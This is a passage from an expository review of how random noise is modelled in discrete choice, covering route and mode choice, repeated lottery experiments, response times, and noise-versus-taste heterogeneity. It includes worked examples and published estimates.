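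They didn't have to choose between constant noise and noise proportional to cost. Chikaraishi and Nakayama (2016), in *Discrete choice models with q-product random utilities*, had developed a model with both as special cases. Its systematic utility is

$$-\theta\,\frac{C^{1-q} - 1}{1-q}$$

The model is a logit when q is 0 and becomes a weibit as q approaches 1. For two routes with costs near $C$, the noise scale is proportional to $C^q$. Fosgerau and Bierlaire had proposed an equivalent formula as an extension of their own model but didn't estimate it.

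Cazor and colleagues estimate q at 0.71, so doubling the cost of a route multiplies the noise scale by about 1.6. The estimate is clearly different from both 0 and 1, so the noise grows with the cost of the route, but more slowly than the weibit assumes.

A value between 0.5 and 1 makes sense for routes. If every kilometre added an independent error, the variance would be proportional to route length and the noise scale to the square root of length, so q would be 0.5. If the error were the same on every kilometre, for example because a cyclist dislikes busy streets and the whole route is busy, the noise scale would be proportional to length, so q would be 1.

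Cazor and colleagues also tested two other explanations for the logit's poor fit. The first is that routes often share streets, so their errors are correlated. The second is that cyclists may never consider routes much worse than the best one, while the logit gives every route some chance of being chosen.

| Also allowed for | Logit | Weibit | q estimated | Estimate of q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −11,087 | −10,495 | −10,363 | 0.71 |
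| Routes never considered | −10,791 | −10,493 | −10,357 | 0.69 |
| Shared streets | −10,315 | −10,206 | −9,747 | 0.62 |
| Both | −9,910 | −9,876 | −9,683 | 0.56 |

Estimating q alone improves on the logit by 724 points. With both corrections in the model, the improvement falls to 227 points, so about two-thirds of the original gain overlaps with the other explanations. The weibit, which fixes q at 1, then improves on the logit by only 34 points.

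The remaining gain doesn't look like overfitting. In ten random splits with 30% of the data held out, estimating q raised the held-out log-likelihood by an average of 208 points with nothing else in the model and by 55 with both corrections. If the gains had carried over in full, they would have been about 217 and 68.

The estimated tastes barely change between versions of the model, unlike in the Danish train survey. In every version, cyclists would ride between 15% and 18% further to use a cycle path instead of mixing with cars.

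### A separate noise scale for each mode

Noise can also depend on the kind of option. Bhat (1995), in *A Heteroscedastic Extreme Value Model of Intercity Mode Choice*, kept Gumbel errors but gave each mode its own scale. He suggested that the scales might differ because of, for example, comfort, which could vary a lot between trains because some are crowded, but little between cars. If the analyst doesn't measure comfort, it adds more variation to the error for trains than for cars.

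With scales $\theta_i$, the chance of choosing option i is

$$P(i) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \prod_{j \ne i} \exp\!\left(-e^{-(V_i - V_j + \theta_i w)/\theta_j}\right) e^{-w}\exp\!\left(-e^{-w}\right) dw$$

This follows the Gumbel derivation in the first section, with one factor for each rival, and gives the logit formula only when all the scales are equal. When the scales differ, the skews of two Gumbel errors no longer cancel, so the choice curve is asymmetric even with only two options.

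Bhat fitted the model to 2,769 business travellers between Toronto and Montreal, from the same 1989 survey as the $142.80 flight in the first section. With the noise scale for cars set to 1, he estimates 1.37 for trains and 0.70 for planes. Flying is usually the most expensive of the three, so the noise doesn't simply grow with price. It could still grow with travel time, because flying is also the fastest.

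The log-likelihood rises from −1,828.9 to −1,820.6, which gives a test statistic of 16.56 for two extra parameters, against a 5% threshold of 5.99. Bhat weighted the sample to match actual traffic, so this test is only approximate. However, both scales also differ significantly from the car's when the standard errors allow for the weights. He also let the errors for cars and trains be correlated, but this raised the log-likelihood by only half a point.

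The better fit raises the typical predicted probability of the chosen mode by just 0.3% of its value, but it changes the forecasts considerably. The table shows the predicted effects of a 10% cut in rail fares on a representative traveller's chance of using each mode.

| Mode | Logit | Separate noise scales |
|---|---|---|
| Train | +19.5% | +11.2% |
| Plane | −4.4% | −2.9% |
| Car | −4.4% | −2.2% |

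The larger error for trains weakens the effect of any improvement in rail service, and the estimated weight on cost is also about a quarter lower. Bhat therefore predicts fewer new rail passengers than the logit does, with proportionally more of them coming from planes than from cars. The estimated value of an hour on board rises from $14.70 to $20.80.

He points to a 1989 report on rail projects whose passenger numbers fell far short of forecasts. The report shows the harm an overestimate can do, but it isn't evidence for unequal noise, because such forecasts can fail for many other reasons.

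Simulations support the concern about forecasts. *Representation of heteroskedasticity in discrete choice models* (2000) compares several models on artificial data with known errors. The logit inaccurately predicted responses to a policy when the noise differed between options. In one case where the noise differed between observations, the logit predicted as well as the correct models and recovered the utility weights accurately.

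Separate noise scales also improve models with other error shapes. In *Heteroscedastic Exponomial Choice*, Alptekinoglu and Semple (2018) gave each product its own variance in their model with left-skewed exponential errors. Across thirty grocery categories, this version fitted significantly better than one with a common variance and generally predicted held-out purchases better. So even if the exponential gets the skew right, the model still needs unequal variances.

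### Washington commuters: a free shape or a free variance

*Semiparametric estimation of a work-trip mode choice model* (Horowitz, 1993) provides the most direct comparison of shape and variance. The data cover 842 people in Washington, D.C., who travelled to work by car or public transport in the late 1960s, according to *Computation of Horowitz's work-trip mode choice model estimates*, a page in the example library of the optimisation program GAMS. The variables are the number of cars in the household and the differences between the two modes in cost, time in the vehicle and time outside it.

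Horowitz fitted models that relaxed different assumptions of the ordinary probit and tested whether the data were compatible with each.

| Model | Shape of the error | Noise scale | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probit, same tastes for everyone | Normal | Constant | Rejected |
| Single-index model | Any | May depend only on the utility gap | Rejected |
| Probit, tastes vary | Normal | Depends on the differences in time and cost | Not rejected |
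| Maximum score | Any | Any | Not rejected |

The single-index model estimates the link function from the data along with the utility weights, so the curve can have heavy tails, be lopsided or take almost any other shape. But the model gives two commuters with the same utility gap the same chance of driving, even if one gap comes from a small difference in cost and the other from large differences that nearly cancel.

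Horowitz, Keane and colleagues (1994), in *Advances in Random Utility Models*, explain that no model of this kind can allow for random differences in taste. For example, suppose commuters value a minute saved at 10 cents on average, with a standard deviation of 5 cents, and the rest of the error is normal with a standard deviation of 50 cents. For one commuter, the bus takes as long as the car and costs $1 more. For another, the bus takes 30 minutes longer and costs $2 less. In both cases, the car is worth $1 more on average.

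The first commuter has a 98% chance of driving, and the value of time doesn't matter because both options take the same time. For the second commuter, differences in the value of time add an error with a standard deviation of $1.50, which lowers the chance to 74%. The gap is $1 in both cases, so a single curve based only on the gap can't predict both probabilities. Differences in taste therefore create noise that grows with the size of the differences between the options.

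The maximum score method estimates utility weights without estimating a curve. It picks the weights that correctly predict the most choices when the analyst always predicts the option with the higher systematic utility. The method works if people choose that option more than half the time, however noisy each choice is. In *A Smoothed Maximum Score Estimator for the Binary Response Model*, Horowitz (1992) developed a smoothed version that makes the uncertainty in the weights easier to calculate. The assumptions behind both versions are too weak to determine whether a commuter's chance of driving is 60% or 95%.

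In Washington, freeing the shape of the curve didn't fix the model, but letting the noise scale vary did, even with a normal shape. This is good evidence that unequal variance explains more than the shape does. The Danish results also support this, because multiplicative errors produce their large gains without an extra parameter. The heavy tails in London are consistent with it too, since the robit is equivalent to a probit whose noise scale changes from choice to choice.

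Failing to reject a flexible model in the Washington data is only weak evidence for it, particularly with a sample of 842 people, about 85% of whom drove. A free curve might also not have been rejected if the formula for utility had been better, for example by allowing a household's second car to have a different effect from its first.

Gu and Koenker (2018), in *Nonparametric maximum likelihood methods for binary response models with random coefficients*, later reanalysed the data with separate models for households with no car, one car and two cars. They left out households with three or more cars, whose members all drove. Their model has no separate error term. Each person has a fixed value of time and a fixed attachment to one mode, and the distribution of these tastes can take any shape.

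The estimated tastes vary widely. Of the 79 commuters without a car, 16 still travelled to work by car. About a tenth of this group seem so committed to public transport that, with equal travel times, they would switch only if the fare were around $8 more than the cost of driving. But they value time outside the vehicle at about $1 a minute, so they would also switch if public transport added ten minutes of it.

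These data record only one journey per person, so Gu and Koenker's model treats every surprising choice as a lasting taste. Someone who took the bus that day because their lift was cancelled would be modelled as having a lasting preference for the bus.

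## What do repeated lottery choices show about noise?

People who face the same pair of lotteries twice often choose differently the second time, more so for some pairs than others. Researchers can therefore use repeated lottery choices to measure how inconsistent one person is, which they can't do with data that has only one journey per traveller. Several experiments also contradict the idea that the noise scale is the same for every pair, but no alternative has explained all the results.

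### How often people change their answer

Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, asked subjects the same 100 questions about pairs of lotteries in two sessions. Carbone and Hey (1999), in *Which Error Story is Best?*, report that there were 80 subjects and that the sessions were several days apart. In the second session, the questions were in a new order and the left and right lotteries were swapped. In each session, the experimenters picked one question at random and paid out on the subject's answer, so a careless choice could cost money.

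In experiments that repeat lottery choices, subjects commonly switch their answer on 15–30% of the repeated pairs. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite a similar figure, with 75–85% of risky choices consistent on average.

If a person picks the preferred lottery with probability p each time, independently, the chance of a switch is 2p(1 − p). A 25% switching rate then implies that p is about 85%, so the person picks the less preferred lottery about 15% of the time. But the 25% is an average over easy and hard pairs, and it would also result if people answered half the pairs by tossing a coin and never changed their answer on the other half.

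Lapses can explain only a little of the switching. Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastically more risk averse*, estimates that Hey and Orme's subjects lapsed in 4.5% of choices, which on its own would make them switch on about 4% of pairs. Changes in mood or finances between sessions can't be the whole explanation either, because people also switch a lot when the two trials are only minutes apart.

Some switching may not be error. People who are indifferent between two lotteries lose nothing by changing their answer, although Hey and Orme's subjects, who could report indifference, did so in only 2.7% of answers. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen point to growing evidence that people often randomise deliberately. The switching rate therefore measures how much people's choices vary but overstates how often they make mistakes.

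### Are mistakes equally likely on every pair?

The standard model of this variability is the Fechner model, named after the psychologist Gustav Fechner. Under expected utility theory, the systematic utility of a lottery is the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The Fechner model, in its usual form, adds noise with a constant scale s to the utility gap between the safer lottery S and the riskier lottery T:

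$$P(S) = F\!\left(\frac{V_S - V_T}{s}\right)$$

If the noise in the utility difference between two lotteries is logistic or normal, the choice model is a logit or probit, and mistakes become rarer as the utility difference grows. In Harless and Camerer's rival model, the error rate is the same for every pair of lotteries.

Carbone and Hey compared the two models on Hey and Orme's data, separately for each subject. They combined each model with nine theories of how people value lotteries, from expected value to theories in which people distort probabilities or anticipate regret. Under expected utility, using the answers from both days, the Fechner model fitted better for 46 subjects and the constant error rate for 34. Across all nine theories, the Fechner model fitted significantly better for 32 subjects and the constant error rate for 21.

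Carbone and Hey conclude that looking for one error model for everybody would be seriously misleading. Their significance test probably exaggerates how divided the subjects are, because it treats the nine fits for each subject as independent, even though all nine use the same answers.

### Tastes that change from choice to choice

In a random preference model, people calculate without error, but their tastes fluctuate. Let β describe a person's attitude to risk at one moment. For each choice, the person draws a new β and picks the lottery that is better under it:

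$$P(S) = \Pr\!\left[V_S(\beta) > V_T(\beta)\right]$$

This resembles the mixed logit without the Gumbel errors, except that tastes vary between one person's choices and not just between people.

Random preferences and Fechner noise predict different responses when all the winning chances shrink by the same proportion. Suppose a person chooses between £30 for certain and an 80% chance of £40, and later between a 25% chance of £30 and a 20% chance of £40, so that each winning chance is a quarter of what it was. Under expected utility, anyone who prefers the £30 option in one pair also prefers it in the other, whatever their utility function. Random preferences therefore predict that the person is equally likely to choose the £30 option in both pairs.

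Under the Fechner model, the utility gap also shrinks to a quarter of its size. A person who picks the certain £30 in 88% of choices would pick the 25% chance of £30 in only 62%. Real subjects often move towards the riskier lottery in the second pair. Economists call this the common ratio effect and have long cited it as evidence against expected utility, but some of the movement could be noise.

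Fechner noise can even reverse a group's majority choice. Suppose that in the first pair, 60% of people prefer the certain £30 by 2 logistic units and the other 40% prefer the gamble by 8. People then choose the £30 option 53% of the time in the first pair but only 42% in the second, even though everyone's preferences stay the same and are consistent with expected utility.

Ballinger and Wilcox (1997), in *Decisions, Error and Heterogeneity*, used common ratio data to test six restrictions on choice probabilities. Two held up, one for individual data and one for aggregate data. The assumptions about differences between people that give the aggregate model its power all failed. A reversal in the majority's choice is therefore weak evidence about preferences or noise unless the experimenter also knows how consistently each person answers.

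### Noise that depends on the range of prizes

Wilcox proposed a third model, contextual utility, in which the noise scale is proportional to the utility range of the prizes on offer:

$$P(S) = F\!\left(\frac{V_S - V_T}{s\,[u(x_{\max}) - u(x_{\min})]}\right)$$

Here u is the utility of money, and $x_{\max}$ and $x_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest prizes in the pair. The idea comes from perception experiments, in which people identifying a musical tone confuse it with others more often when the experimenter uses a wider range of tones.

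Wilcox's main argument for the model concerns risk aversion. Take a choice between £100 for certain and an even chance of £50 or £150, with utility given by

$$u(x) = \frac{x^{1-\rho}}{1-\rho}$$

A higher ρ means more risk aversion. When ρ is 0.5, the certain £100 has a utility of 20.00 and the gamble 19.32, a gap of 0.68. With logistic noise and a scale of 1, the Fechner model predicts that the person takes the certain £100 in 66% of choices. The prizes span a utility range of 10.35, so the gap is 6.6% of the range. With s at 0.1, the contextual utility model also predicts 66%.

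The next table repeats the calculation for other values of ρ, keeping both noise parameters fixed.

| ρ | Fechner, certain £100 chosen | Contextual utility, certain £100 chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 66% |
| 0.9 | 55% | 77% |
| 2 | 50.1% | 92% |

In the Fechner column, a very risk-averse person chooses almost at random because a higher ρ flattens the utility function over these prizes, which shrinks every utility gap relative to the noise. An analyst who saw only the choices of people with ρ at 0.5 and ρ at 2 would wrongly conclude that the group with ρ at 0.5 was more cautious. Dividing each utility gap by the range of utilities removes this problem.

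Giving each person a separate noise scale removes the flattening only partly. Wilcox estimated ρ and the noise scale separately for 53 subjects who had each made 500 choices in an experiment by Hey. Subjects whose ρ was 0.1 higher typically had a noise scale about 35% lower, which roughly offsets the flattening for prizes between £0 and £150. For prizes between £100 and £200, the same relationship would again imply that very risk-averse people choose almost at random. A low estimated noise scale in a Fechner model therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a person chooses carefully.

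### Contextual utility predicts better than it fits

Wilcox compared four noise models on Hey and Orme's data: the Fechner, random preference and contextual models, and a ratio model, in which the odds depend on the ratio of the two lotteries' utilities, as in the weibit. He combined each with expected utility and with rank-dependent utility, a theory in which people give distorted weights to probabilities.

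The four prizes were £0, £10, £20 and £30, but each pair of lotteries used at most three of them. To measure fit, Wilcox estimated the models on three of the four possible sets of prizes. To test prediction, he estimated them on two sets that included £0 and predicted choices between lotteries with prizes of £10, £20 and £30. This was a hard test because subjects picked the safer lottery 76% of the time in the two estimation sets and only 38% of the time in the predicted set, even though the pairs had the same probabilities.

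| Noise model | Fit, expected utility | Prediction, expected utility | Fit, rank-dependent | Prediction, rank-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fechner | −5,311.4 | −2,409.4 | −5,207.8 | −2,394.8 |
| Ratio | −5,448.5 | −2,373.1 | −5,306.5 | −2,450.4 |
| Random preferences | −5,348.4 | −2,356.6 | −5,218.0 | −2,335.6 |
| Contextual utility | −5,297.1 | −2,302.6 | −5,190.4 | −2,281.4 |

Contextual utility has the best log-likelihood in every comparison. Its lead over the Fechner model is only 14 to 17 points in fit, which isn't statistically significant, but 107 to 113 points in prediction, which clearly is. In prediction, contextual utility typically gives the lottery people chose a probability about 3% higher, in relative terms, than the Fechner model does.

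The noise model also matters more for prediction than the theory of preferences. With contextual noise, replacing expected utility with rank-dependent utility improves the fit by 107 points but the prediction by only 21. An economist who judged models by fit alone would work mostly on the theory of preferences. But this was a single prediction task, so the size of the noise model's advantage could be quite different for other prizes.

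Wilcox (2015) repeated the comparison in a new experiment, testing a simple logit against three models in which noise depends on the pair of lotteries. The first was contextual utility, which ties noise to the range of prizes. The second was decision field theory, in which a person's attention moves between the possible outcomes before a choice, so the noise depends on how the outcomes differ. The third came from work by Peter Fishburn and Pavlo Blavatskyy. All three predicted new choices better than the logit did. The second and third models use different formulas from contextual utility, so the result is stronger evidence that noise varies between pairs than that it follows the range of prizes.

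### A pattern that contextual utility misses

In *Testing the 'standard' model of stochastic choice under risk*, Butler, Isoni and Loomes (2012) describe an experiment in which the noise attached to a bet seems to change with the alternative. They asked 138 students to compare a 25% chance of winning £40 with two series of alternatives, certain amounts from £4 to £10 and chances between 10% and 25% of winning £60. The students also compared the same alternatives with a chance of winning £10, which was 90% for half of them and 65% for the other half. Each student made every choice at least three times.

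As the certain amounts rose, students gave up the £40 bet more gradually than the £10 bets. This would normally mean that the value of the £40 bet is noisier. But as the chances of winning £60 rose, they gave up the £10 bets more gradually. Even a Fechner model that gives each lottery its own noise scale can't explain both results, because the £40 bet would have to be both more and less noisy than the £10 bets.

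For 101 of the 138 students, the choices changed in the direction of the overall pattern, and for 19 they changed in the opposite direction, so the pattern wasn't just an effect of averaging over different people.

Contextual utility explains the first half of the pattern. When the alternative is a sure amount, the prizes run up to £40 in one comparison and £10 in the other, so the noise is greater for the £40 bet. But when the alternative pays £60, the prizes range from £0 to £60 for both bets, so the model gives them the same noise scale.

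Blavatskyy's model doesn't have this limitation. It starts with a baseline, the best lottery that is no better than either option in any respect, and compares how far each option exceeds it. If B is the baseline, the simplest version is

$$P(S) = \frac{V_S - V_B}{(V_S - V_B) + (V_T - V_B)}$$

When the choice is between a 65% chance of £10 and a certain £4, the baseline is a 65% chance of £4. When the alternative to the same bet is a 10% chance of £60, the baseline is a 10% chance of £10. Because the baseline depends on both options, the same bet can look noisy when paired with one alternative but not with another.

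The table shows how many percentage points a bet's choice share falls under each model when the alternative improves. The calculations use parameters from Butler and colleagues and the £10 bet with a 65% chance of winning. In the random preference model, the person draws one of twenty utility functions, ranging from very risk-averse to risk-seeking.

| Model | £10 bet, certain £4 becomes £8 | £40 bet, certain £4 becomes £8 | £10 bet, chance of £60 rises from 10% to 20% | £40 bet, chance of £60 rises from 10% to 20% |
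|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual utility | 63 | 23 | 20 | 20 |
| Blavatskyy | 40 | 17 | 22 | 40 |
| Random preferences | 70 | 20 | 25 | 65 |

Blavatskyy's model and random preferences both reproduce the reversal. They also rule out choosing a 65% chance of £10 over a certain £10. Contextual utility with these parameters predicts that students would make that choice 4% of the time, but they almost never did.

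Butler and colleagues didn't fit any of the models to their data, so the reversal shows what contextual utility gets wrong but not which rival is best. Random preferences account for this experiment's results well but predicted Hey and Orme's choices worse than contextual utility did.

### The noise model can change the estimated attitude to risk

*Judging statistical models of individual decision making under risk* (Drichoutis and Lusk, 2012) fitted different noise models to the same 1,680 choices by 84 Greek students. The students answered ten questions in which one lottery paid €2 or €1.60 and the other paid €3.85 or €0.10. The chance of the higher prize rose from 10% to 100% over the ten questions. The students also answered the same ten questions with all the prizes multiplied by five.

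Drichoutis and Lusk call their error models Fechner and Luce. In their formulas, the Fechner model is a probit and the Luce model is a logit, both with the same utility gap, so the models differ only in their link functions.

| Noise model | Log-likelihood, expected utility | ρ, expected utility | Log-likelihood, rank-dependent | ρ, rank-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probit, constant scale | −748.6 | 0.68 | −747.9 | 0.65 |
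| Logit, constant scale | −738.1 | 0.68 | −737.3 | 0.64 |
| Probit, contextual scale | −723.6 | 0.58 | −702.8 | −0.04 |
| Logit, contextual scale | −719.2 | 0.60 | −705.6 | −0.02 |

The link function hardly affects ρ, and neither does the contextual scale under expected utility. But in the rank-dependent model, the contextual scale moves ρ from a value that indicates clear risk aversion to roughly zero, and distorted probabilities account for the students' caution instead. The estimated distortion is so strong that the students would practically ignore any chance below 20%, which makes this explanation hard to believe despite its better fit.

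The logit fits better than the probit in three of the four comparisons, but the probit fits better when the model combines rank-dependent utility with a contextual scale. Which noise distribution fits better therefore depends on what the analyst assumes about utility and scale.

The two versions of the questionnaire used the same prizes, except that one set was five times larger, so the contextual scale matters only for comparing small and large stakes. With the first model's estimate of ρ, multiplying the prizes by five increases every utility gap by about 67%, so a constant scale implies that students choose more consistently when the stakes are large. A contextual scale implies no change in consistency, and it fits better by 19 to 45 points without an extra parameter. It also improves predictions for students left out of the estimation.

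Drichoutis and Lusk's estimates of ρ differ most in models where some choices follow expected utility and the rest follow rank-dependent utility. The lowest and highest estimates across all their models, −0.63 and 0.69, are both for the expected utility part of these mixed models, one with a constant-scale probit and the other with a constant-scale logit. The estimated share of choices in that part also changes, from 14% to 85%.

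Much of this seems to be a swap of labels. In both models, a large group of choices has ρ near 0.68 and little or no distortion of probabilities, and a small group has ρ near −0.6. The large group is labeled rank-dependent in the probit version and expected utility in the logit version.

### What response times add

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) showed in *Time Will Tell* that analysts who record response times as well as choices can infer which option a person prefers without assuming an error distribution.

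Without assumptions about noise, even a clear majority of choices doesn't show which option a person prefers. Suppose that, with noise included, A's utility is 1 unit higher than B's in 60 choices out of 100, and B's is 3 units higher in the other 40. The person picks A more often, but B's utility is 0.6 units higher on average. If the noise averages zero, B has the higher systematic utility.

Response times help because people usually decide faster when the gap is larger. In this example, the 40 choices of B would be quick and the 60 choices of A slow. To rule out such cases, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues require that

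$$F_B(t) \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,F_A(t) \quad \text{for every time } t$$

where p is the share of choices of A, and $F_A(t)$ and $F_B(t)$ are the shares of A and B choices that take no longer than t. Multiplying both sides by 1 − p gives a simpler reading. However short the time limit, the choices made within it must include at least as many of A as of B.

If G is the gap in a single choice, including noise, a time limit corresponds to a minimum size g for the gap. The condition therefore means that G is above g at least as often as it is below −g, for every g. Since

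$$E[G] = \int_0^{\infty} \left[\Pr(G > g) - \Pr(G < -g)\right] dg$$

the average gap can't be negative, so A is at least as good as B. The analyst doesn't need to know how much faster people decide as the gap grows, only that they do.

Every model with symmetric noise, including the logit and probit, satisfies the condition as long as larger gaps produce faster choices. An analyst who correctly believes in the logit therefore loses nothing by using this test. If the condition clearly fails, either the noise is asymmetric or response times don't follow the gap in the assumed way. Random preferences can easily produce asymmetric noise, and an analyst couldn't detect it from choices between a single pair.

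If noise is symmetric, response times can also rank options that nobody has compared directly. Suppose people choose Z over X 80% of the time, so noise reverses the gap in value between them in 20% of choices. By symmetry, the gap is more than twice its average in another 20%. People choose faster when the gap is larger, so these are the fastest quarter of the choices of Z, and the slowest of them marks the response time for a gap of twice the average. If that time is three seconds for Z against X and two seconds for Z against Y, the average gap is larger between Z and Y, so X is better than Y.

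The ranking from response times can contradict the ranking from choices alone. If people choose Z over Y only 75% of the time, a model with equal noise would rank Y above X. The response times suggest instead that the comparison between Z and Y is noisier. If the noise does have the same distribution in every pair, an analyst can use response times to predict the exact probability of choosing X over Y, without assuming that the distribution is normal or logistic.

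The method depends on the link between response time and utility. Extra randomness in response times does no harm if it comes from an independent source and doesn't systematically reverse that link. But if one lottery takes longer to read or understand, a slow choice may be weak evidence of how close the options were. *Who Likes It More?* (Alos Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) extends the approach to group preferences in surveys, where it can also measure biases in how people respond.

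## Does noise differ between people, tasks and moments?

The noise scale seems to differ between tasks and between moments, but researchers can't tell from choices alone how much it differs between people, because less noise and stronger tastes produce the same pattern of choices. Comparisons between tasks are easier to interpret, because researchers can give different tasks to the same people or to randomly assigned groups.

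### Testing whether two groups differ only in noise

In 1993, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published a test for comparing the noise in two sets of choices. If two groups have the same tastes but different noise scales, their fitted utility weights should differ by a common factor. The test first checks whether the weights differ in this way and, if so, whether the factor differs from 1.

Suppose one group of shoppers chooses between kettles in a survey at home, and another group answers it in a busy shop. An analyst fits a separate logit to each group and gets the following weights, which are made up for this example.

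| Feature | At home | In the shop | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price, per $10 | −0.80 | −0.42 | 0.53 |
| Boils quickly | 1.20 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Longer guarantee | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Noisy when boiling | −0.60 | −0.29 | 0.48 |

The ratios are all close to 0.5, which suggests that the noise scale is about twice as large in the shop. To test this, the analyst fits two more models to the combined data. In the first, both groups share one set of weights, but a single factor multiplies all the shop group's weights. In the second, the groups share both the weights and the noise scale.

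Suppose the two separate logits have a total log-likelihood of −2,200.0, the model with a common factor has −2,202.1, and the fully shared model has −2,230.0. The separate logits use eight parameters and the model with a common factor uses five. Twice the difference in their log-likelihoods is 4.2, below the 5% threshold of 7.8 for three extra parameters, so the analyst can't reject equal tastes. Forcing the noise scales to be equal as well gives a test statistic of 55.8, far above the threshold of 3.8 for one parameter, so the analyst concludes that the groups differ in noise.

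If the price ratio had been 1.1 and the others 0.5, the first step would probably have failed. The groups would then differ in their tastes, and no single number could describe the difference in noise. With a small sample, the first step can pass just because the weights are too imprecise to show a difference.

According to Sawtooth Software's *Statistical Testing*, market researchers use the test to compare men with women, different regions, or successive waves of a survey. In these comparisons, a common factor may reflect how much each group cares rather than how noisily it chooses. If the researcher had randomly assigned the kettle shoppers to the two places, the two groups should care about kettles equally on average, and noise would be the more natural explanation.

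Swait and Louviere compared choices between two options with ratings of each option as acceptable or unacceptable, using the same features in both tasks. According to Bradley and Daly's summary in *Use of the logit scaling approach to test for rank-order and fatigue* (1994), the features had the same relative importance in both tasks, but the choices were somewhat less noisy.

### Do some people choose more randomly than others?

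Louviere and others went on to argue that much of what analysts call differences in taste is really a difference in noise between people. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, built a model that allows for both. Person n's vector of utility weights is, in its simplest version,

$$\beta_n = m_n(\beta + \eta_n)$$

where β holds the average weights, $\eta_n$ holds the person's own departures from them, and $m_n$ is a positive multiplier that stretches or shrinks all the weights together. The multiplier is the inverse of the noise scale, so a person with a small $m_n$ chooses more randomly. Fiebig and colleagues gave $\eta_n$ a normal distribution and $m_n$ a lognormal one, which means that the logarithm of the multiplier is normal.

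They fitted the model to ten surveys, along with simpler versions in which only the multiplier varies, only tastes vary, or neither does. The table shows the log-likelihoods.

| Survey | People | Choices each | Neither varies | Only multiplier | Only tastes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic tests, Jewish sample | 210 | 16 | −3,717 | −3,223 | −2,500 | −2,480 |
| Genetic tests, general sample | 261 | 16 | −4,649 | −3,567 | −2,946 | −2,914 |
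| Mobile phones | 493 | 8 | −4,475 | −4,102 | −3,962 | −3,949 |
| Pizza A | 178 | 16 | −1,657 | −1,581 | −1,379 | −1,324 |
| Holidays A | 331 | 16 | −3,066 | −2,967 | −2,504 | −2,469 |
| Pap smears | 79 | 32 | −1,528 | −1,124 | −923 | −914 |
| Pizza B | 328 | 32 | −6,747 | −6,607 | −5,857 | −5,668 |
| Holidays B | 683 | 32 | −13,478 | −13,027 | −11,570 | −11,446 |
| Charge cards A | 827 | 4 | −3,354 | −3,217 | −2,735 | −2,734 |
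| Charge cards B | 827 | 4 | −4,100 | −3,947 | −3,364 | −3,364 |

Letting the multiplier vary always improves on the plain logit, often by hundreds of points for a single extra parameter. The gain is much smaller once tastes vary too, ranging from nothing for the second set of charge cards to 189 points for Pizza B. Even so, in all ten surveys, some model with a varying multiplier scores best on two criteria that penalise extra parameters. In the first survey, the full model implies that a person at the 90th percentile of the multiplier has weights about three times as large as those of a person at the 10th.

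The Pizza B survey shows that the improvement comes from respondents at two extremes. Of the 328 respondents, 24 always chose the pizza with fresher ingredients and 27 always chose the cheaper one. Others responded so little to any feature that a coin toss predicted their choices better than the model with normally distributed tastes. A varying multiplier fits both extremes better because it can make all of a person's weights very large or very small.

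This hardly changes forecasts of total demand. If one pizza firm switched to fresh ingredients and charged $4 more, the full model predicts 51% of people would choose it, and the model with only normal tastes predicts 52%. But the full model predicts that about 8% of people would be almost certain to choose the firm and 5% almost certain not to, while the other model predicts practically nobody at either extreme.

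Fiebig and colleagues also found that the multiplier alone achieves 40–71% of the total improvement over the plain logit in the surveys on medical tests and mobile phones, but only 13–23% in those on pizzas, holidays and charge cards. They suggest that people differ more in noise when the options are complex.

Another explanation is that people disagree about whether they want a thick crust or a holiday abroad, while nearly everyone wants a medical test to be cheap and accurate. A multiplier changes the size of a person's weights but not their signs, so it would explain less about pizzas and holidays even if people's noise differed as much there as it does for medical tests. But this doesn't account for the charge cards, since people mostly agree about fees.

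### Noise or correlated tastes?

*Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* (Hess and Rose, 2012) rejects the claim that models like this one separate noise from taste. A multiplier makes people's weights rise and fall together, but correlated tastes do the same. For example, anglers who care more than average about how many fish a site has also tend to care more about its scenery. A model that allows for a multiplier but not for correlated tastes will treat these anglers as less noisy than others.

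The algebra is simplest when the multiplier and the tastes are all lognormal. Suppose a trip has only a time and a cost, and a person's weights on them are $\theta_T = m\beta_T$ and $\theta_C = m\beta_C$, where m, $\beta_T$ and $\beta_C$ are independent. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\ln\theta_T) = \mathrm{Var}(\ln m) + \mathrm{Var}(\ln\beta_T)$$

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ln\theta_T, \ln\theta_C) = \mathrm{Var}(\ln m)$$

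The choices depend only on the θ's. A model with correlated lognormal tastes but no multiplier can have the same variances and covariance, and it then predicts exactly the same choices.

Hess and Rose demonstrated this on 17,020 choices by 2,197 people in a Danish survey about travel time and cost.

| Distribution of tastes | Tastes may be correlated | Log-likelihood without multiplier | Log-likelihood with multiplier |
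|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No | −9,663.6 | −9,367.5 |
| Normal | Yes | −9,654.0 | −9,347.3 |
| Lognormal | No | −9,462.8 | −9,326.5 |
| Lognormal | Yes | −9,326.7 | −9,323.9 |

With normal tastes, adding a multiplier improves the fit by about 300 points because a normal variable times a lognormal one has a more flexible distribution than a normal variable alone. Researchers would once have taken this gain as strong evidence that people differ in noise. With correlated lognormal tastes, the gain falls to 2.8 points, and Hess and Rose attribute even that to simulation error because the models with and without the multiplier are formally the same.

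The lognormal model with a multiplier and uncorrelated tastes fits as well as the one with correlated tastes and no multiplier, so we can't tell from the choices which is right. By the formula above, noise accounts for about 95% of the variance in the logarithm of the time weight under the first model's estimates, and none of it under the second's.

Forcing all differences between people into the multiplier is also risky. In the Danish data, this improves the plain logit's log-likelihood by 1,121 points but lowers the estimated value of an hour from 38 to 9 kroner.

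Fiebig and colleagues' comparisons are open to the same objection, because they always modelled tastes as normally distributed. They tested on simulated data whether their criteria could detect a varying multiplier, and the best criterion was right in 68 of 80 cases. But the simulated tastes were all normally distributed too, so the test couldn't show how well the criteria work when tastes follow another distribution.

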